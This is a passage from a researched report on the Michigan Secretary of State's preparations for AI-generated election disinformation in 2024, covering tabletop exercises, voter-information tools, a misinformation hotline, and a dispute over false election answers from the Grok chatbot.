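# How Jocelyn Benson's office prepared Michigan for AI election deception in 2024

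## What Benson's office expected AI to do, and what it had the power to do

The November 2024 presidential election was the first that American officials ran after cheap tools for faking voices, images and text had reached the general public. Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's secretary of state, was largely responsible for preparing the swing state for those tools. Their best-known product is the deepfake, which is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Benson's office worried at least as much about ordinary false text. Misinformation is false information of any kind, and it becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive.

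Benson, a Democrat, has been secretary of state since 2019 and ran the 2020 and 2024 elections. She was elected governor in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Democrat Jocelyn Benson wins election for governor in Michigan*, 2026) and takes office on New Year's Day (Arney, *Jocelyn Benson elected Michigan's next governor*, 2026).

### Who runs an election in Michigan

The *Michigan Election Law* (1954) makes the secretary of state the state's chief election officer, with "supervisory control" over local election officials, but county, city and township clerks run the elections. City and township clerks keep the voter registration records and administer every election, from president to village council, while county clerks train the precinct workers. The Michigan Bureau of Elections' *Election Officials' Manual* (2017) gives the number of county and local officials as 1,604 and calls the system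 the most decentralized in the nation. Benson usually described it as 83 counties and 1,520 jurisdictions.

The Michigan Legislature also specified the secretary's supervisory duties. The secretary issues instructions, directs clerks on the proper way to conduct elections, supplies each precinct with a manual, sets the training curriculum and keeps a team ready to settle disputes on election day. The secretary can also investigate possible violations of election law, but must then refer them to the attorney general or a local prosecutor, who brings any charges. A separate board of two Republicans and two Democrats certifies statewide results.

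Benson's department could teach clerks what a cloned voice might sound like and tell voters where to check a rumor, but it could not charge the person who cloned the voice. It also could not create the offense, because only the legislature writes the law. Benson could and did lobby for rules on AI in political messages, and the legislature passed some before the 2024 election.

Benson counted on some help from outside the state, including from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helped states with election security in 2024. CyberScoop's *Secretaries of State brace for wave of AI-fueled disinformation during 2024 campaign* reported that CISA had worked with states and social media companies in earlier elections to counter false claims about voting. A federal court had since barred the Biden administration, including CISA, from discussing domestic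 disinformation with those companies. Benson seemed fairly relaxed about the order at first, saying that it removed "a source of verification in some ways" but left the companies with their own responsibilities. She sounded more concerned on 12 March 2024, at the hearing that the U.S. Senate Committee on Rules and Administration published as *Administration of Upcoming Elections* (2024). Although the Supreme Court had paused the order while it reviewed the case, she told senators that the ruling still made it a lot harder to work with the platforms.

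### The five threats of November 2023

Benson's *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written statement dated 8 November 2023, is her fullest account of what AI might do. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, convened the forum as a series of sessions on AI. Benson attended on behalf of the country's secretaries of state, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Secretary Benson calls for federal, state laws to protect elections* (2023). Earlier sessions had covered deepfakes, the impersonation of candidates and campaign advertising, so Benson set those aside and concentrated on five problems that she thought especially acute for election administrators.

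Hyperlocal disinformation topped the list of expected threats, meaning false claims about voting at a named place, such as long lines or violence at one precinct. Polling place locations are public because voters need them. Someone who wants to keep people at home can feed that data to an AI model and get back many believable messages, each with the right street or school in it. In Benson's example, a man gets a text warning of long lines at his precinct, and a woman sees a post claiming that flooding has moved her polling place. Both messages are false, and each is more convincing because it names a site its reader knows. Benson acknowledged that voter suppression is old. On this account, AI made it possible to produce many detailed messages with almost no effort, where earlier a person would have had to write each variant by hand.

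Two weeks earlier, in a webinar that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *Elections in the AI Era*, Benson had explained why such small lies might matter in a national race. A handful of states, and perhaps a handful of precincts within them, could decide the presidency, so somebody trying to change the outcome would not need to fool the whole country. At the Aspen Cyber Summit in New York, which Smalley covered in *AI-generated disinformation a top concern for 2024 elections*, Benson also imagined false, AI-generated calls for violence at a precinct on election day.

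The second threat was to voters whose first language is not English. A foreign influence operation used to need considerable resources to write credibly in several languages. Large language models, which generate and translate text, had removed much of that need, and multilingual speech models were doing the same for audio. Benson expected the translated falsehoods to slip past fact-checking organizations. Part of the worry was WhatsApp, which is popular in many of these communities, keeps conversations closed to outsiders, and by then let a user message hundreds of people at once.

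Benson's third concern was harassment of election officials and poll workers. People could use AI to mass-produce threatening and inflammatory material, enough to confuse voters or even provoke violence, and aim it at people with no means of protecting themselves or their families. Benson wrote that intimidation was already driving officials out of the job and that AI could make it worse. In a later interview, WKAR's *Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson talks poll worker safety, AI misinformation* (August 2024), she said election workers should expect deepfakes that mimic voices, as well as death threats, bomb threats and "swatting", in which a caller reports a false emergency to bring armed police to someone's home. Benson had been the target of two swatting calls that month.

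Biased purges of the voter rolls, the fourth item, need not involve deception. Unlike everything else in the statement, they might be the work of a public official acting in good faith. Federal law requires states to keep their registration lists up to date by removing people who have died or moved. Benson feared that overeager local governments, partisan legislatures or outside groups would use AI for part of this work. A model trained on past removals learns from any mistakes in them. If earlier purges had wrongly removed students or people without stable housing more often than others, the model could keep flagging the same groups, only faster and while appearing neutral. Benson also named communities of color among those at risk.

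The last threat was cyberattack. Attackers were using AI to find weaknesses in code, write better phishing emails (messages that trick the recipient into opening a harmful file or giving up a password) and plant ransomware, which locks a computer system until the owner pays. Benson warned that such attacks could cause a "catastrophic systems freeze" in an unprepared state. They predate AI. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* describes how Russian military intelligence broke into an American election vendor shortly before the 2016 election and used what it found to send infected emails to 122 local election officials. Benson argued that AI raised the speed, scale and sophistication of these attacks beyond what a poorly funded state agency could handle alone. Her warning was as much a request for federal money as a forecast, and the department's press release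 listed it as a need for investment.

### What changed by March 2024

Four months later Benson returned to the Senate and submitted *Testimony of Jocelyn Benson, Michigan Secretary of State* (2024) to the Rules Committee. Much of the text was the same. She kept the passage on hyperlocal disinformation nearly word for word, including the two voters, the long lines and the flood, and did the same with the passage on cyberattacks. She shortened the section on language minorities and removed the complaint about WhatsApp.

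Benson's testimony dropped the purging of voter rolls. She gave no reason, and any explanation would be a guess, though the subject fits poorly in a document about deception and threats. It still came up at the hearing, where Janai Nelson, president of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, told the senators that activists in Georgia were already using AI to challenge registered voters en masse.

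In her 2023 testimony, Benson included harassment of election workers among the things AI would make worse. In 2024 she gave harassment its own section, where all the examples were of people threatening people: a man who approached Detroit's clerk, Janice Winfrey, on a morning walk, a voicemail telling a former clerk in Rochester Hills that she deserved a knife to the throat, and a county elections director who heard that he would be "hanged for treason". Benson now linked harassment to AI indirectly, arguing that lies about election work lead to threats against election workers, so more misinformation would mean more threats, whatever tool had produced it.

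Benson also added an actual case to her testimony, the robocall with a fake Biden voice that had reached New Hampshire voters before their primary in January. She added a call for CISA and its parent department to be aggressive in identifying threats and warning local officials about them. She also said more about the law, describing Michigan's new rules on AI in politics, welcoming a federal ban on robocalls with AI-generated voices and urging senators to pass a bill against deceptive AI content about federal candidates.

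Benson shortened the list further in the five minutes she was allowed for an opening statement to the U.S. Senate Committee on Rules and Administration. She mentioned false reports of lines and floods, money for cybersecurity and threats to officials, but not language minorities. "I am not just talking about deepfakes," she told the senators, and then described the voter with the text message. Hyperlocal disinformation was the only AI-specific threat covered in full in every version, which is reasonable evidence that Benson took it most seriously.

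### Confusion, chaos and fear

The lists reflected a theory of what an attacker would want, which Benson explained most clearly in the Council on Foreign Relations webinar for state and local officials. She said adversaries had three goals: confusion, so that voters would disengage; chaos, so that citizens would decide democracy was not working and give up on it; and fear, so that people would think something bad might happen to them if they voted. None of these requires changing anyone's mind about a candidate. A false report of a flood, for example, succeeds if it keeps a voter home, whichever party that voter supports.

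Benson told the same audience that foreign adversaries had not generally gone after "the hardware of elections", and that the likelier targets were voters and the officials who serve them. At the March hearing, Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said that the country was in some ways less protected than in 2020. Benson answered that the voting system was secure because it used paper ballots, audits and several other layers of checks. She therefore expected foreign powers to try to fool voters about their rights rather than damage infrastructure. In February, in Michigan Public's *Michigan's elections chief wants to protect voters, poll workers and democracy itself* (2024), she had called misinformation the "No. 1 security concern", up from roughly a top-three priority before the 2020 election. In October, CBS News quoted her in *Michigan Secretary of State warns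 of bad actors* as saying that adversaries would try to "hack voters' minds".

Senator Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, questioned this emphasis at the hearing, replying that election officials still worried about infrastructure, including government websites and registration databases. Benson's own request for cybersecurity money suggests that she did too. The two positions can be reconciled. Paper ballots and audits protect the count, but they do little for a registration system that ransomware has frozen on election morning. An attack on a computer system can also be a way to deceive voters. Brian Kruse, who runs elections in Douglas County, Nebraska, told the committee that his big worry about cyberattacks was someone hacking his office's website to post false information or results.

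Benson expected the deception to come from both foreign and domestic sources, but she talked most about Russia, Iran and China. She argued that these governments had more to gain than in 2016 or 2020 because the winner in 2024 would shape American policy on foreign wars, above all the one in Ukraine. She also thought that false stories could spread more easily because social media had become a less reliable source of information. In August 2024 she told WKAR that Michigan in particular was a target, and cited a warning about Iran that US intelligence agencies had issued the week before.

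Benson expected the deception to continue after the polls closed. She told CyberScoop that in 2020 state officials had been better prepared for lies before the vote and had badly underestimated how many would come afterward.

These were all forecasts, and Benson warned in the October 2023 webinar that even what officials knew to be possible could change within six months. She said the technology would probably look very different by the election. Michigan was setting up groups of experts to follow it. In the meantime, the department could start with the people it expected adversaries to target, because it already had the authority to instruct clerks and inform voters.

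## Rehearsing AI incidents with clerks and police

Benson's department prepared clerks partly through tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an invented emergency while an organizer gives them new details. Participants find out, while mistakes do little harm, who would have to make each decision and whether they know how to reach each other.

### How an exercise runs

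Ann Arbor held its own exercise in December 2023, which the city's emergency manager later described to other Michigan clerks. *Election Emergency Preparedness and Continuity Planning* (Parmenter, 2024) lists the participants as the city's emergency team, the city and county clerks' offices, the University of Michigan, Benson's office and the state Bureau of Elections. In the scenario, a winter storm cut power across the city and disrupted the February presidential primary. Participants discussed whether the city could reschedule the election. They also noticed that an emergency message, such as one telling people to stay home, may conflict with the usual message to vote.

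Organizers often describe an opening situation, let people respond and then add a complication, known as an "inject". At a session for journalists in Arizona, News From The States reported, participants received an email mid-discussion about a get-out-the-vote campaign's AI chatbot that was giving voters wrong information. A neighboring (fictional) county was already holding a press conference. Participants in that position have to decide who checks the facts, whom to call, what to tell the public and which of their other work can wait.

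Ann Arbor came away with a written emergency plan, including a directory of contacts at each agency, and scheduled a second exercise for August 2024. The plan's ten headings, as Parmenter lists them, include bomb threats, civil unrest and public alerts on election day, but not AI or false information.

### The regional sessions

In April 2024 Benson toured Michigan for exercises with clerks, police and emergency responders. The Washington Examiner's *Michigan election officials run ‘tabletop exercises’ to prepare for nightmare scenarios*, drawing on Detroit Free Press reporting, listed the locations as Detroit, Grand Rapids, Lansing, Traverse City and Marquette. The list may have changed, since Johnson (2024), in *Benson*, quoted her in July naming Flint but not Lansing.

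The Committee for Safe and Secure Elections, a national group that brings election offices and police together, supplied the trainers. It conducted the Traverse City exercise, according to 9&10 News' *Security exercise conducted in Traverse City* (2024). Benson's office helped sponsor and coordinate it, according to an Associated Press account in Newsday (2024). The trainers were Tina Barton, the former Rochester Hills clerk who had received the threatening voicemail Benson described to the Senate, and Justin Smith, a retired Colorado sheriff.

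Barton played the voicemail to several dozen clerks and officers in Traverse City. She then described several situations and asked how they would respond, when they would call the police and when they would tell the public. In one, an election office receives a letter containing fentanyl, as offices in several states had the previous fall. A clerk and her deputy realized they always opened the mail together, so a single envelope could incapacitate them both. Smith explained to the clerks that police had traditionally stayed away from elections because they did not want to interfere with anyone's right to vote.

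The Traverse City session covered an AI robocall telling poll workers to stay home on election day. The Washington Examiner reported that something similar had already happened in New Mexico, where an AI-generated message in the name of the secretary of state told poll workers they were not needed. *Election staff, law enforcement practice emergency election scenarios*, WGVU's report on the West Michigan session, describes scenarios in which people blocked voters, interfered with election processes and turned violent. It calls AI "another concern", but Benson's comments on AI in the report are about new laws and alert citizens, not the drill.

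Benson said in Democracy Docket's *AI's Impact on Elections* that the exercises also trained people to stop the harmful effects of AI from spreading. The news accounts describe only safety drills that included at least one AI scenario, which was aimed at poll workers. None mentions the threat Benson ranked first, false reports to voters about a named polling place. However, reporters did not list every scenario, so AI may have been a larger part of the exercises than their accounts suggest.

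Benson said in July that the exercises had involved "just about every clerk" from the cities she named. Her deputy, Edevbie, wrote in *Election Officials Are Ready for November* that more than 600 election officials and police had attended the department's trainings. Even if all of them were clerks, they would make up well under half of Michigan's roughly 1,600 county and local clerks.

Officials outside Benson's office made their own preparations. The prosecutor and clerk of Macomb County, north of Detroit, held a training in 2024 that the county described as the first joint meeting of all its police agencies and election officials, which suggests the two groups had had little contact before. Attorney General Dana Nessel sent police a letter on election law that her department said would help them assess violations and resolve incidents. Police academies do not teach election law, as Barton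 pointed out in The Mining Journal's *Pocket guides on election laws offer bridge between election officials, law enforcement* (2025), so her committee produces pocket guides on it.

### The Bipartisan Policy Center's exercise

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, held a separate Michigan exercise in June 2024 that focused mainly on AI. It was the third of five, after Georgia and Pennsylvania and before North Carolina and Ohio. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Jackson, Weil and Adler, 2024) reports the results of all five together. The series included election officials, emergency managers and the National Guard, along with groups mostly absent from the regional sessions, such as technology companies and internet security specialists.

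Participants split into four teams. One worked on what election officials should do, and another on the role of journalists, technology companies and other outsiders. A "blue sky" team could imagine unlimited resources. The fourth team, the "disruptors", invented new scenarios, which were added midway through the discussion. Together, the organizers and participants came up with eight types of threat.

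| Type of threat | Response that participants or the center favored |
|---|---|
| Fake media about candidates | Leave it to journalists and technology companies |
| False information on when, where or how to vote | Spread correct information through every available partner |
| Fabricated evidence of misconduct | Answer quickly, pointing to safeguards already explained to the public |
| Conspiracy theories built on real errors | Investigate first, then be open about the mistake |
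| Impersonation of election officials | Check with colleagues through known channels |
| AI-generated spam and fake complaints | Answer in batches and make mass filing harder |
| Threats to people, buildings or ballots | Plan with police in advance |
| Refusal to certify results | Explain election procedure to judges beforehand |

Jackson and colleagues concluded that AI mostly worsened problems election offices already had, such as fraud rumors and cyberattacks, and that offices could adapt their existing plans. Some of the most alarming scenarios hardly needed AI. In one, harmless white powder on ballots in a drop box could delay a count while someone tested the powder.

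Election officials quickly decided that candidate deepfakes were not their responsibility, because ruling on campaign material would look partisan. They were also not worried about a fake call from the secretary of state. They said major policy changes do not arrive by personal phone call, and some would check with other offices in a group chat before believing one. They thought it more likely that someone would impersonate a local official in a call to temporary poll workers, which is similar to the robocall Barton described in Traverse City. Temporary workers are a plausible weak point because they are presumably less familiar with the official channels.

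None of this can be credited to Michigan alone, because the center pooled the results from five states and, to encourage frankness, attributed no remark to any person or institution. It also did not publish a list of participants, so its report does not establish whether Benson's staff attended. The conclusion about AI is plausible, but it is the judgment of people discussing hypothetical cases, and the exercises did not test it.

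### A false report of violence

Benson had warned the Senate about AI-generated claims of violence at particular precincts, and one of the center's scenarios used the same idea. The case below is invented, except for the responses credited to a source, which come from documented plans or advice.

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on election day a video spreads through a Michigan township. It seems to show a man firing a rifle outside the elementary school where people are voting, but the school is quiet.

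The clerk first has to find out whether the video is true, and phones the head of the precinct. Participants in the center's exercises suggested giving police the contact details of every precinct supervisor, so that an officer could make the same call. A member of Benson's staff may also be close enough to look. In a February interview with NPR, which Michigan Public republished, Benson had said that one would be within five minutes of every polling place, ready to respond to worrying reports, including those on social media. At this stage it hardly matters whether AI made the video, because an old clip from another state would require the same phone call.

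The sheriff's choice is harder because somebody must go in case the shooting is real, but a row of patrol cars outside the school could frighten voters and seem to confirm the rumor. Here the sheriff sends one car and holds the others nearby until the precinct head reports that all is well, a plan that is much easier to agree on in April than during the November election.

The next step is to inform the public. The center's participants advised officials to "investigate and diagnose" before speaking, because withdrawing a hasty denial could do more damage than a delay. They then favored using every available channel, from local television to emergency text alerts. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) recommends practicing until an office can update its website and all its social media accounts in under 30 minutes.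 It also advises documenting an attack and reporting it to the proper authorities. In the invented case, the clerk saves a copy of the video and at 10:25 posts that police have checked the school and that voting continues.

The organizer then adds an inject in which new versions of the video name eleven other schools. Participants in the center's exercises had warned that many drills involve a threat to one polling place, while threats to all of them would require a massive response. The sheriff in this example does not have twelve cars to spare, so the county depends on its phone list and on how quickly twelve precinct heads answer.

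### The panic button and the security grants

Benson also wanted poll workers to be able to call for help without drawing attention. In the same February 2024 interview with NPR, she said they would have a number to text that reached local police, a local election official and her office at once. By late July she was calling it a "panic button type of communication", similar to what Georgia had done in 2022. The department was piloting it in the August primary and hoped to have it in place by November, but only where clerks agreed to set it up.

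According to The Livingston Post's *Benson launching panic button pilot for ’24 election worker safety* (2024), Benson said the idea for the panic button came from the planning exercises. She had already described the text line in February, so the idea cannot have started with the April sessions, though it may have come from earlier ones. It is unclear how many polling places had the button by November. According to an undated FOX 2 Detroit item, *Michigan SOS Jocelyn Benson*, the state had installed direct emergency lines to local police, which may or may not be the same system.

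The button was mainly for protection against real violence. It could also help somewhat in identifying a false report, since a precinct under attack would probably have sent a text. But the lack of a text would be only weak evidence that a report was false, especially where the clerk had not adopted the system.

The Michigan Department of State's *Secretary Benson launches new tools, updates to boost election security* (2024) announced an additional $5 million in grants to local jurisdictions on 26 September, only 40 days before the election. Clerks could spend the money on physical security, protection against cyberattacks or voting equipment. Congress provided the funds under the Help America Vote Act, and the department said it had based the program on CISA's recommendations and on security exercises with local officials. Divided evenly among Michigan's counties, cities and townships,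 $5 million would come to about $3,100 each.

Election offices had received such funds before. Benson had spoken in April of grants to help them with security, and in the National Press Foundation's *Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson Explains Polling Place Protections* (2024) she said federal pandemic relief had paid for bulletproof glass and security workers. Justin Roebuck, the Ottawa County clerk, said visitors to the county courthouse, where some of his staff worked, had to pass through metal detectors, but his election office five miles away had none.

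### Arizona's deepfakes

Benson told Democracy Docket that Michigan's exercises were "not unlike" Arizona's. Both states brought clerks and police together, but Arizona used far more AI. Its secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, held a two-day exercise in December 2023 with the Brennan Center and two other organizations. Harris and colleagues describe ten teams of eight to ten people, given a budget too small to buy every protection on offer. A team that bought training against phishing emails did not face the phishing attack.

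Participants then heard a cloned voice of a state official ordering them to keep polling places open because of a nonexistent court order, and saw AI-generated photos of an election official apparently involved in a crime. For the most part, the organizers did not tell them what was fake until the end of the second day.

Fontes told Congress in *Statement of Adrian Fontes* (2024) that his office had organized six exercises around the state, a further series for police and one for journalists, all with AI content. He said a deepfake of him was nearly impossible to detect until it spoke French and Chinese, languages he does not speak. According to The Cipher Brief, the organizers also made deepfakes of several county election supervisors.

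Playing a fake robocall in an exercise, rather than just discussing one, tests whether clerks notice that a procedure applies as well as whether they know it. Arizona had an easier job, though, because it has only 15 counties, and 14 of them sent people to the December exercise. Michigan could not have gathered clerks from all 1,520 of its cities and townships in one room.

### Whether the exercises helped

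The best evidence that such exercises change behavior comes from Arizona. Harris and colleagues report that by the second day, many participants were asking callers for credentials and checking information in group chats with the secretary of state's office and police. This is encouraging, but people who have spent a day being fooled will expect more of the same, and the organizers did not measure whether the habit lasted until November.

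There are smaller signs of learning in Michigan, such as Ann Arbor's emergency plan and the two officials who reconsidered opening the mail. The accounts of the 2024 sessions come from reporters, organizers and participants. None is an after-action review of what participants got wrong and whether they later fixed it, and none compares participating offices with others. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Michigan Election Security Recommendations* advises local officials to practice their response plans together but does not evaluate the sessions.

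Hoax threats on election day came close to being a live test of coordination with police. Benson said in TV20 Detroit's *Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson addresses threats from Russia* that the threats reached four voting locations and an office in Lansing. A state spokesperson told News From The States that the Michigan State Police had cleared the polling places. The FBI said many of the threats made across several states appeared to come from Russian email domains. Benson said voting in Michigan continued without disruption, unlike in Georgia.

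Officials would hope for that result after a year of rehearsals, but five threats are not many for a state of Michigan's size, and police might have handled them just as well without the exercises. A bomb hoax also doesn't require AI, so the episode is weak evidence of how clerks would have coped with a cloned voice or a convincing video. The exercises continued in 2025, when the Michigan Bureau of Elections scheduled four of its own, focused on emergency response plans. It invited clerks to bring a colleague from IT, communications, legal or the police to the last one.

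## Getting correct voting information to voters

Benson's department tried to reach voters before false claims did, because even clerks who have rehearsed their response can't correct a claim until they hear about it, and by then some voters may have stayed home. Officials could not expect to catch every fake, especially in private chats, but voters who already know where to look up their polling place can do so whether a rumor came from a person or from AI.

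In the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, Benson called this kind of education "our best antidote to misinformation". Her department already taught people when and how to vote, and she wanted to add a lesson about AI so that voters would be ready to doubt fakes. She hoped trusted messengers would do much of the teaching. These are people a community already believes, such as pastors or coaches, who agree to pass on official voting information.

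### From a task force to ambassadors

Benson described the first version of this network at a meeting of secretaries of state in July 2023. According to Votebeat's *In a volatile information landscape* (2023), she gave it the working name Truth Tellers Task Force and said that faith, business and sports leaders would answer voters' questions. The main reason for it was the big changes to the voting rules that Michigan voters had approved the year before, rather than AI. Benson expected people to exploit confusion about the changes, and said her office would have to "prebunk and debunk". Prebunking means giving people the facts about a false claim before they meet it.

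By November 2023, Michigan had a statewide Voter Confidence Council with ten local committees, including one for Detroit. Benson described its members in much the same way, so it was probably the task force under a new name. Rahal (2023) reported in *Benson warns Detroit City Council of 'deceitful tactics,' AI interference* that the committees would start in January to give community leaders information on voting early and spotting misinformation. AI now had a larger part in Benson's argument. She told the Detroit City Council that it would amplify the "traditional lies and deceitful tactics" people already used against Detroit voters, such as robocalls in 2020 suggesting that voting by mail could cause trouble for anyone with an outstanding arrest warrant.

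The statewide council met on 25 January 2024, and Benson posted a photo of its members, adding labor and education leaders to the earlier list. Michigan News Source, a news site critical of Benson, could find no press release or membership list, and her office did not answer its questions, so it is unclear what the committees told people about AI or how many people they reached. Employers had a parallel effort, Michigan Business United for Elections. Both the department and the Detroit Regional Chamber's *Across Michigan, These Groups are Trying to Fight Misinformation and Energize Voters* (2024) presented it as a way to restore faith in elections.

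In July 2024 Benson opened the messenger role to anyone who wanted it. The Michigan Department of State's *Secretary Benson* (2024), which announced the Democracy Ambassador program, offered volunteers regular updates, fact sheets and ready-made social media posts. The department wanted them to share the facts in their communities and "squash misinformation before it spreads". An ambassador could post a fact sheet in a family group chat that officials would not see, the sort of place Benson had worried about in 2023. The announcement did not mention AI or materials in other languages, and it gave no target for sign-ups.

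A month later, when Saliby of WKAR asked about AI impersonation, Benson described Michigan's new laws and then said they were much less powerful than voters who know the facts and act as "ambassadors" for those facts.

### The texting service and the Fact Center

On 26 September 2024, the day absentee ballots became available, Benson announced more tools at the Detroit Pistons' practice center, where she also asked the basketball team's players and staff to serve as trusted messengers. One tool was a texting service. Voters who texted VOTE to the Michigan Department of State got a single reply with links to help with requesting an absentee ballot, finding an early voting site, planning for election day, becoming a poll worker and reading the League of Women Voters' election guide. Because voters had to text first, the service might have made an unsolicited message about a moved polling place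 look more suspicious, but voters could not use it to check whether that polling place had flooded.

Benson also relaunched the Election Fact Center, a state web page that answers common questions and false claims about Michigan elections. It probably reached some people through journalists. In October, PolitiFact's *Social media posts mislead about Michigan voter rolls* (2024) used the Fact Center to check a claim that the state had more registered voters than eligible ones. Musk had also posted about the claim. The rolls include inactive registrations, which officials remove after a set period.

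Another claim, that Michigan had 168,000 duplicate or fake ballots, grew out of a mistake in a data report. The department's spokeswoman, Angela Benander, explained in Lead Stories' *Michigan's Qualified Voter File Did Not Allow 168,000 Duplicate or Fake Ballots* (2024) that a formatting error had listed a voter's ballot once for every address linked to that voter. Each person still had only one recorded vote. The department also directed the fact-checkers to its Fact Center.

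Neither claim needed AI, and the September announcement did not mention AI. The department did not say how many people it expected the tools to reach. The Fact Center was useful against rumors about how the whole system works, which people repeat for weeks. But a page of general facts can do little against Benson's biggest worry, a lie about voting at one school on one morning.

### Reporting false claims to the state

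The department needed voters to report local rumors. Benson had already given out the reporting address on election day in 2020, in the Michigan Department of State's *Statement from Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson on correcting misinformation* (2020), while rebutting false claims in Flint. By 2023 there was also an online portal, and she told local officials that it took reports of all kinds of misinformation, including AI-driven misinformation. Attorney General Dana Nessel promoted the address before the August 2024 primary. Michigan News Source's *Nessel on Lookout for Election Misinformation* (2024) noted that the state wanted reports to include the date, the time, an example and any supporting documents.

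In *Inform yourself on Michigan elections*, the Michigan Department of State promised to investigate reports and "follow up when necessary". It also used the reports to update the Fact Center. Benson said in the 2023 webinar that a "rapid response network" already traced and answered false reports of violence or closed polling places, and that it would have to expand because of AI. She did not explain who belonged to the network or how fast it worked.

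One week of reports to the hotline is public. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan election misinformation hotline stuffed with spam* describes 818 pages of emails from 1 to 7 August 2024, which the outlet obtained through a records request. Most were notices that somebody had signed the hotline's email address up for mailing lists on subjects such as Christianity and career advice. Others were insults or jokes, including a complaint that a friend had driven a golf cart into a sand trap. About 25 seemed genuine. The outlet put this at 3% of the total, but it appears to have divided by the number of pages rather than emails, so the real share may be different.

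Eight of the 25 emails were about a candidate for township supervisor. Nessel had sent this candidate a cease and desist order before the emails arrived, so they cannot have prompted it. The order concerned alleged misinformation about a change in polling places, which is very similar to the hyperlocal disinformation Benson described, although the outlet mentions no use of AI.

Participants in the Bipartisan Policy Center's exercise had worried that AI-generated spam would swamp election offices. In this case, pranksters caused much the same problem with mailing lists. The 25 real reports still had some value, since one prompt warning about a hoax might justify a lot of sorting. The department did not respond when the outlet asked how the system had performed. It evidently thought the idea worth keeping, because Benson asked voters for reports again before the November 2025 elections, according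 to Michigan News Source.

### The objection to an official judge of truth

The Mackinac Center, the free-market think tank that publishes Michigan Capitol Confidential, objected to the whole idea in *Michigan Secretary of State flirts with censorship in new honest dialogue plan*. It accepted that lies meant to frighten people out of voting are a legitimate concern and pointed out that Michigan was already prosecuting some. But it argued that Benson had not defined the misinformation she wanted people to report. She had instead directed residents to Snopes, FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, which the center considers left-leaning. The center thought that letting a Democratic official spend public money rebutting whatever those organizations disliked would "inevitably favor one political party over the other". It wanted candidates and parties to correct misinformation instead.

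In *Secretary Benson statement on former President Trump's false claims of voter fraud* (Michigan Department of State, April 2024), Benson urged people to debunk misinformation even when it came from a former president or the Speaker of the House, both Republicans. Michigan News Source took the statement as a sign of partisanship and wanted proof that the Voter Confidence Council was not an arm of the Democratic Party.

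Benson replied in general terms. "It is not a partisan role," she told a House committee about her job, adding that it was not a political role either, even though voters elect the person who holds it (Michigan Department of State, *Secretary Benson testifies on Michigan's secure, transparent elections*, 2024). This fairly describes what the job should be, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which is about what a partisan might do with the power to label statements false.

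The accusation of censorship seems overstated. The Mackinac Center quoted Supreme Court justices on the principle that the remedy for false speech is more speech, and a rebuttal on a state website fits that principle. Benson could not take down a post or charge its author. The complaint about definitions is stronger. Michigan News Source reported that the Bureau of Elections had specified what it counted as election misinformation, but Benson's appeal covered anything "misleading or inaccurate" about voting or elections. Limiting the appeal to false statements about when, where and how to vote would have addressed much of the objection, but it would have left out claims about fraud.

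### Grok and the social media companies

Election officials can rebut a false post, but they rely on the company hosting it to remove it. The Cipher Brief explained that when election officials raised a concern, CISA would contact the social media company, which often took the material down. After leading Republicans accused CISA of running a censorship operation against conservatives, the agency stopped passing on these concerns and reduced its other work with the companies. Even before then, state officials had complained that federal agencies were slow to tell them about viral falsehoods.

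The 2023 court order against federal contact with the companies did not specifically cover the states, so secretaries of state could still approach the companies directly, though they could only make requests. Minnesota's secretary, Steve Simon, told Votebeat that he and his colleagues "are not regulatory bodies".

Benson and Simon tried this in August 2024, after a mistake by Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. Within hours of President Biden's withdrawal from the election on 21 July, people were sharing a false answer from Grok that "the ballot deadline has passed for several states", with Michigan among the nine listed. Five secretaries of state told Musk in a letter that all nine could still change the presidential candidates on their ballots. The Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) sent the letter on 5 August. Anyone who believed Grok's answer might have concluded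 that the Democrats could no longer replace Biden in those states.

Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and X warned them to verify its answers. But the secretaries wrote that the error had spread to several platforms and reached millions of people, and that Grok repeated it until X corrected it on 31 July, ten days after it first appeared. They asked X to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. OpenAI had already arranged for ChatGPT to do this. X did not respond to questions from the Associated Press (Fernando, 2024, *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok*).

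On 21 August, X told Simon's office that Grok would now direct people with election questions to Vote.gov, a federal site, according to the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024). The letter probably led X to add the link, but it cannot have caused the correction, which came five days before the letter. The link was a modest gain, because it does not make the answer below it accurate. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, pointed out that the change also did not seem to affect the fake images of candidates that people were making with Grok.

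One of the five signers, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania, was a Republican, which helped make the letter look less partisan. But CNBC reported that Benson's office was investigating a pro-Trump political committee that Musk had created and was funding.

None of Benson's five threats from 2023 covered this kind of case, in which a chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody appears to have meant to deceive. Some of her colleagues had anticipated the problem. Karen Brinson Bell, who ran North Carolina's elections, told The Cipher Brief that she had asked five chatbots about her state's voting practices and several had given her false information.

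### Whether early warnings and corrections work

Researchers have tested messages much like Michigan's, though not Michigan's own program. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. The first involved 3,772 Americans just before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read articles about Republican judges and officials who had affirmed Biden's 2020 victory. The researchers chose these sources because people tend to believe someone who speaks against their own side's interest. A second group read prebunking articles, which warned that politically motivated groups were trying to mislead voters, then used CISA material to explain safeguards such as the testing of voting machines. A third group read about unrelated subjects. The second experiment repeated the design with 2,949 people in Brazil after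 its 2022 election, which President Jair Bolsonaro had lost.

| Share of people who | Unrelated articles | Credible sources | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Biden as rightful winner (US) | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Accepted Biden as rightful winner (US Republicans) | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
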